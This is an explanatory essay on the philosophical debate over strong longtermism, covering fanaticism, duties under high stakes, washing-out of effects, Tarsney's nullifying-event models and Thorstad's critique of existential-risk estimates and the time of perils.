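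A critic can object that the people who live under the dictator would not have existed in the better future, so the dictatorship is not worse for them either. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a view is implausible if it does not let us compare outcomes that contain different people. "Wide" person-affecting views avoid this problem by pairing each person in one outcome with someone in the other and comparing their welfare, and these views tend to support the same conclusions about AI as utilitarianism.

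The reply works less well with the restricted estimate, which leaves out digital minds. If an AI without feelings replaced humanity, this would be an extinction like any other, so only the dictatorship would count. Even so, the factor of 4,000 is a large margin. Spending $1 billion to lower the chance of a lasting dictatorship by 1 in 100,000 would do as much good as spending it on bednets if the dictatorship made life worse, on average, by only 1/4,000 of the value of a life saved.

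*Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or one particular very high value. If many outcomes in between are also likely, preventing catastrophes is not the only way to improve the far future.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They ask the reader to choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone. It seems at least permissible to save the 1,000. If so, maximising expected value may be the wrong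 rule when probabilities are very small, and longtermist projects usually offer small probabilities of very large benefits.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. The argument starts with 1,000 lives saved for certain and compares this with a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. In each later gamble, the chance of success is 1 per cent smaller than in the last and the prize is ten times larger, or larger still if necessary. Each gamble looks better than the one before. After about 2,750 steps the chance is one in a trillion, and anyone who accepted every step should prefer the last gamble to the sure thing, as long as "better than" is transitive.

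A person who wants to avoid this conclusion without giving up transitivity must refuse some step, however large the prize becomes. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity" and show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and that it can make a choice depend on distant events that the choice cannot affect. Research on alternatives is at an early stage, and Greaves and MacAskill only tentatively conclude that the objection fails.

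They also argue that the probabilities are not so small that acting on them would be fanatical, at least for a whole society. A cyclist who wears a helmet on a 35-mile ride guards against a roughly one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider that fanatical. By their assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But this reply works less well for their other examples. The pandemic programme would have about a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing extinction, and further asteroid detection about a 1 in 300 billion chance, which is close to the odds in the quintillion-lives example.

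An individual has an even smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe. At the rate assumed for AI safety, a $10,000 donation has a one in ten billion chance of doing so. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may be too small to act on for someone who takes the objection seriously. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) likewise suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

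### From value to duty

Deontic strong longtermism says that people making certain decisions, such as which charity to give to or which career to pursue, ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend it with a "stakes-sensitivity" argument, which says that when a great deal of value is at stake, people ought to choose one of the best options unless doing so would violate a serious prohibition or require more than a comparatively minor personal sacrifice. They think the stakes are this high for a donor choosing between charities or a graduate choosing between careers.

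The principle is fairly modest. It does not permit torture for the sake of future generations, and it allows a parent to put her child's life first. In wartime, most people accept that citizens may have to give up luxuries and even risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a limit to the sacrifices people can be morally required to make, rich societies are nowhere near it.

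In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects an earlier version of the principle with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones, however many viewers are watching. But Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, letting the match continue would produce more value. If so, high stakes are not always enough to create a duty to do what is best.

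Mogensen's main objection concerns the identities of future people. Suppose Hiroko has an infection that will cause any child she conceives now to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Suppose also that blindness makes a life somewhat worse, though still well worth living. Mogensen agrees that it would be better to wait, but doubts that she has a duty to. It seems permissible to have the blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than the sighted one. Anyone who thinks it is impermissible to have the blind child rather than the sighted one must explain why, and Mogensen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory.

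Longtermist projects also change who will be born. If Hiroko has no duty to bring about the better life, perhaps we have no duty to bring about a better future population. Much more is at stake in the second case, but Mogensen replies that Hiroko could face the same choice repeatedly. If she is permitted to conceive without delay each time, she is presumably permitted to plan to do so every time, and the total loss of value can then be as large as we like.

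This step is open to doubt, because a person may be free to refuse any one appeal from a charity without being free to refuse every appeal she ever receives. Greaves and MacAskill object that the reasoning would also undermine the duty to fight climate change, since most of the damage will affect people who are not yet born and whose identities depend on climate policy. Mogensen presents his view as plausible enough to be a serious obstacle for longtermists, but says it needs further scrutiny.

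Other critics object to adding up small benefits to many people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, describes Lisa, who must choose how to spend $1 million on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. On a "partially aggregative" view, many smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if each is close enough to it in seriousness, so Lisa should save the life, even if the foundation would do more good in total.

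Longtermists mostly want to prevent catastrophes, not minor ailments. But each future person gains only a tiny chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and on some views a tiny chance of a large benefit is itself a minor benefit. In her chapter in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, Emma Curran considers the complaints that future people could make against us. On the AI assumptions, someone living in the year 3000 could complain that we left her with an extra 1-in-100,000 risk by not spending $1 billion. That complaint looks weak compared with the complaint of someone we left to die.

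Mogensen thinks this objection proves too much. If a guaranteed benefit to one identified person always came first, we would have to save one dying patient rather than vaccinate a population and save millions of people we cannot identify. Greaves and MacAskill similarly point to soldiers in the Second World War, who had a duty to fight although each of them made almost no difference to any particular civilian. They admit that these soldiers were not giving up a chance to save many identified people. But donations to bednet programmes don't usually save identified people either, since nobody can tell which children would have died without a net. Bednets and AI safety therefore differ in degree, although each child's chance of benefiting from a bednet may be much larger than any one person's chance of benefiting from AI safety work.

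Heikkinen disagrees with Mogensen about how serious the problem is. He concludes that longtermists cannot accommodate anti-aggregative views and will have to argue against them. A donor who only wants to do as much good as possible can ignore this dispute, unless she thinks the limits on adding up benefits also affect which outcomes are better.

### Rejecting longtermism without looking at the facts

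Wilkinson (2023) argues in *How to neglect the long term* that anyone who would reject longtermism whatever the facts turned out to be must hold that a small chance of improving the far future, say 1 in 1,000, could never be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive now, no matter how many future people there were or how much better their lives could be. Many critics think they can dismiss even the axiological claim by rejecting utilitarianism or expected value, but to dismiss it whatever the facts, they would have to accept this implication too.

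Most of these critics would also deny that a great future with a mediocre present can be better than a great present with a mediocre future. Suppose that in one outcome, ten present people have a welfare of 100 each and 990 future people have 50 each. In the other, the ten present people have 60 each and 990 different future people have 100 each. The second outcome has almost twice the total and average welfare, and a more equal distribution. Someone who denies that it is better must hold that the ranking depends on something besides total welfare, average welfare and equality.

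A defender of a person-affecting view can answer that the first outcome is better for the ten present people and worse for nobody, because its future people would not otherwise exist. Wilkinson derives further results intended to show that this answer has serious drawbacks, and suspects that they are worse than the drawback of accepting longtermism. On Wilkinson's view, critics would do better to dispute the empirical claims about how many people will live in the future and how much anyone can do for them now.

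## The washing-out objection and Thorstad's critique

An action now can improve the far future only if the difference it makes lasts. To estimate its value, we can take each future date, multiply the chance that the difference still stands by the value at stake then, and add up the results. Greaves and MacAskill consider the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference usually shrinks so fast that near-term effects make up most of the total. If this were true of every action open to us, strong longtermism would be false even with a pure time discount rate (δ) of zero.

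The hypothesis concerns expected effects, not actual ones. A conversation that delays someone by a minute today may change who is alive in the year 3000. But if the change is as likely to make the world worse as better, it adds nothing to the conversation's expected value.

### Which effects last

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the effects of most decisions do wash out. Some of his evidence comes from economic studies of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. One apparent exception is the slave trade, which may have permanently reduced trust and incomes in the worst-hit parts of Africa. But it also killed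 and enslaved millions of people at the time, so its later effects do not clearly outweigh its immediate ones.

Even when an effect lasts, people can rarely tell in advance whether it will be good. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and Thorstad thinks it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better. With so little evidence, we should give similar probabilities to large benefits and large harms, which then mostly cancel in expectation. People can also choose only among the options they know about. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness would improve the whole course of history, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find them.

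Thorstad concludes that longtermism holds for far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. He allows that it may have held when the US Congress decided to fund the search for dangerous asteroids. He concedes less here than he seems to, because Greaves and MacAskill defend their thesis only for the most important decisions.

Their answer to the washing-out hypothesis is that some states of the world are persistent, meaning that they are expected to last extremely long once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, since an extinct species does not come back. If humanity survives a dangerous century, its survival may also last for a very long time. An action that makes survival more likely therefore has an effect that need not fade. However, both states have to persist. Preventing one extinction achieves little if something else would soon have killed everyone anyway.

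### Tarsney's two models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how long such a difference would have to last. In the example, a philanthropist has $1 million to spend. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health) at 30 QALYs per life. The money could instead go toward reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this reduction that come after those thousand years, and asks whether they exceed 10,000 QALYs.

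He deliberately uses a low estimate of how much a million dollars could raise humanity's chance of survival. He assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10<sup>16</sup> hours of work in that period, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, or one in 50 trillion.

The difference then lasts until the first "nullifying event". This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money helped to save, or the arrival of a replacement, such as another intelligent species that would have evolved on Earth if humanity had died out. If nullifying events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. A constant δ produces a discount factor of the same form, but r is a forecast of how often nullifying events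 will occur.

In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value, v<sub>e</sub>, every year:

EV = p × v<sub>e</sub> × ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

The integral runs for 500 million years, until the Earth may become uninhabitable. Tarsney sets v<sub>e</sub> at 6 billion QALYs, so the money produces an expected 0.00012 QALYs in the first year. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is about 1/r and the total is about 0.00012/r. The total exceeds 10,000 QALYs only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year, or fewer than one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney thinks new intelligent species may well evolve more often than that.

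In the cubic growth model, humanity starts to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light:

EV = p × ∫ (v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub> × n(t)) e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

Here n(t) is the number of stars settled after t years, and v<sub>s</sub> is the yearly value produced around each star, which Tarsney sets at 300 million QALYs. Within the Milky Way, n(t) grows with the cube of time. The integral of t<sup>3</sup>e<sup>−rt</sup> is 6/r<sup>4</sup>, so making nullifying events ten times rarer makes settlement about 10,000 times more valuable. The money now does more good than the supplements if r, the rate of these events, is below 0.000135 per year, or about one every 7,400 years.

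The table gives the far-future benefit of the $1 million as a multiple of the benefit from supplements.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Steady state on Earth | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The steady-state result depends heavily on the low value of p. If $1 million could lower the risk by one in ten billion, and each future year of life on Earth had 100 times the value of a present year, spending the money this way would do more good than spending it on supplements at any r below 0.006.

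Nobody knows what r is, and averaging over the possibilities favours the longtermist option, just as averaging discount factors favours the lowest rate. Suppose someone thinks space settlement has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and that, if it does happen, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. The probability of both is one in a million. In that case the money would do at least 47 million times as much good as supplements, so this possibility alone makes it at least 47 times as good in expectation.

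Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it relies on such small probabilities. The money has a one-in-50-trillion chance of making a difference, and most of its expected value depends on a further one-in-a-million chance. Someone who rejects fanaticism could accept the whole calculation and still buy the supplements. Tarsney also expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, since later generations can undo a reform or might have made it anyway.

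### Infinite effects, cluelessness and negligible chances

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably expect a present action to improve the world a billion years from now. One of his three arguments relies on the small chance that an action will have infinitely many good and bad effects. An expected value that includes both infinite gains and infinite losses is undefined, and adding a finite benefit does not change that. Schwitzgebel concludes that we need to discount or ignore very distant effects. But a gift of bednets might have infinitely many effects too, so the problem affects all expected-value reasoning. Ignoring everything after a billion years would solve the problem and keep nearly all the value in the table above.

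According to the argument from cluelessness, we cannot tell which actions make the distant future better. For example, a nuclear war that left some survivors might make their descendants cautious enough to avoid extinction later. We may not even know whether humanity's survival would be good overall. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if we are uncertain enough about this, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

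The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that it would be surprising if nuclear war were good for the long term. He argues that if some plausible models give no information about an action's distant effects and others imply that they are good, the average is still positive. Anthony DiGiovanni objects in a comment that this reasoning fails for people who cannot give precise probabilities. They may only be able to say that an action's expected value lies between a large loss and a large gain, and a slight reason for optimism would not move that whole range above zero.

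Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument is that even if an action is more likely to do good than harm, its influence has to survive too many later events. If each thousand years brought a 1 per cent chance of cancelling the effect, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of lasting a billion would be a decimal with more than 4,000 zeros. But this rate corresponds to an r of about 0.00001 per year in Tarsney's settlement model, and at that r the money still does 33,000 times as much good as supplements, nearly all of it in roughly the first million years. Schwitzgebel could therefore be right that an action's influence is negligible over a billion years without refuting longtermism about the next million.

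### Why high risk lowers the value of survival

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of extinction risk. Toby Ord, for instance, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such estimates weaken the case, because they imply that humanity would probably not last much longer even if it survived this century.

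His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives it, this century and all later ones together have an expected value of v/r. The benefit is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

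If the risk is 20 per cent, for example, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, so the benefit is 0.1v. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.1 points, but survival is worth 100v, so the benefit is again 0.1v. However low the risk, eliminating it for this century would add no more than v, the value of one century.

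This can greatly reduce Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. They assumed that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If total risk stays at 20 per cent a century and each century contains 10 billion lives, surviving this century leads to an expected 40 billion later lives. Spending $100 would then save 0.04 future lives, compared with 100 on the restricted estimate. That is still more than the 0.025 lives saved by bednets, but strong longtermism requires a much larger advantage. A pessimist could answer that a higher risk is also easier to reduce. If the risk from AI were 10 per cent and $1 billion still prevented 1 per cent of catastrophes, $100 would save 4 future lives.

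Economic and population growth raise the value of survival, but they also make the value of reducing existential risk fall more steeply as the risk per century, r, rises. Suppose the first century is worth v and the nth is worth n² times as much. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent then adds about 50,000v when r is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5v when r is 20 per cent. Even reducing risk in every century helps less than one might expect. If each century is worth v and r is 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in all centuries adds only 0.56v.

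### The time of perils

A pessimist can avoid these results by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, the view that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Suppose the risk falls from 20 per cent this century to 0.01 per cent in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and raising the chance of survival by 2 percentage points adds 200v, which is 2,000 times as much as before.

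The dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts ten centuries, the same cut adds 27v. If it lasts fifty, the cut adds only 0.1v, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. The later risk also has to be very low. After a two-century period of danger, the cut adds 160v if the risk falls to 0.01 per cent but only 1.6v if it falls to 1 per cent.

Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a fall in risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united, but Thorstad finds these hopes too vague. A world government would protect only twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and about six times as many as India or China. Safety might therefore be up to twenty times as important to a world government as to the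 smaller country, but the hypothesis may require risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology, such as engineered pathogens. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

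Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A Mars colony would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence or from people who deliberately spread a disease. Colonies many light years away might be safer, but founding them would take millennia.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the period of danger by controlling other risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is important because several of his critics rely on this possibility.

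### How likely lasting safety has to be

Chappell argues that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. An expected value is an average over all the models we find credible, and a model with very high stakes can dominate it. Thorstad's figures illustrate this. If we give a 1 per cent chance to a fall in risk after this century and a 99 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times its value under constant risk alone. The possibility that risk falls contributes more than half of the total whenever its probability is above about 1 in 2,000.

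The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false", while the published version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell argues that neither description would be enough to show that the stakes are low.

Thorstad replied in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, that critics cannot simply assign the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is now very high, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He added that anyone can invent other futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and that most of these must have tiny probabilities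 because they exclude one another. Chappell answered in the comments that the carols future is far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad's paper had never argued that the probability of the time of perils was negligible.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that there is a substantial probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. He puts it at 5 or 10 per cent, though he describes this as his subjective judgement. He reasons that nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger of developing superintelligent AI only once. Superintelligent AI might also turn out to be impossible, or a benevolent system might protect people from other risks.

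He also objects to treating the extinction rate as known. At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If we give rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent a 50 per cent chance each, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18 per cent.

Risk could also decline gradually. One commenter on Chappell's post argued that a risk proportional to 1/N in the Nth century would be enough, because the expected value of the future would then be infinite. But if the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 after that, and so on for a billion years, the expected future is only about 58 centuries long. If the risk is half as large in every century, the expected future is about 13,000 centuries long. A gradual decline can thus make the expected future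 very long, but its length depends heavily on how low the risk is along the way.

### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists often overestimate the value of preventing extinction by making three errors:

- They confuse the risk in one century with the risk over humanity's whole future. To raise the chance of surviving a billion years by one in a million, we would have to make that chance at least one in a million. This requires an average risk below about 1 in 700,000 per century.
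- They ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if another catastrophe is likely to follow.
- They assume that future people will fill all the space available to them, although birth rates tend to fall as countries grow richer.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that these corrections are too small to matter. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce extinction risk to almost zero, and a 10 per cent chance that it would survive long enough to do so, preventing a catastrophe becomes 100 times less valuable. This hardly matters if the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> people. A 1 per cent chance that people will try to create as large a population as possible reduces the value by another factor of 100.

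Thorstad answers that these factors compound. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, money spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as money spent on bednets. If that estimate depends on an assumption with a 1 per cent probability, the advantage falls to a factor of 40, and with a second, independent assumption that is equally improbable, bednets do more good. On their main estimate the advantage is a factor of 40 trillion, so AI safety would still do more good if the estimate depended on six such assumptions. But the probability that all six are true is one in a trillion, and even then the money would have only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.
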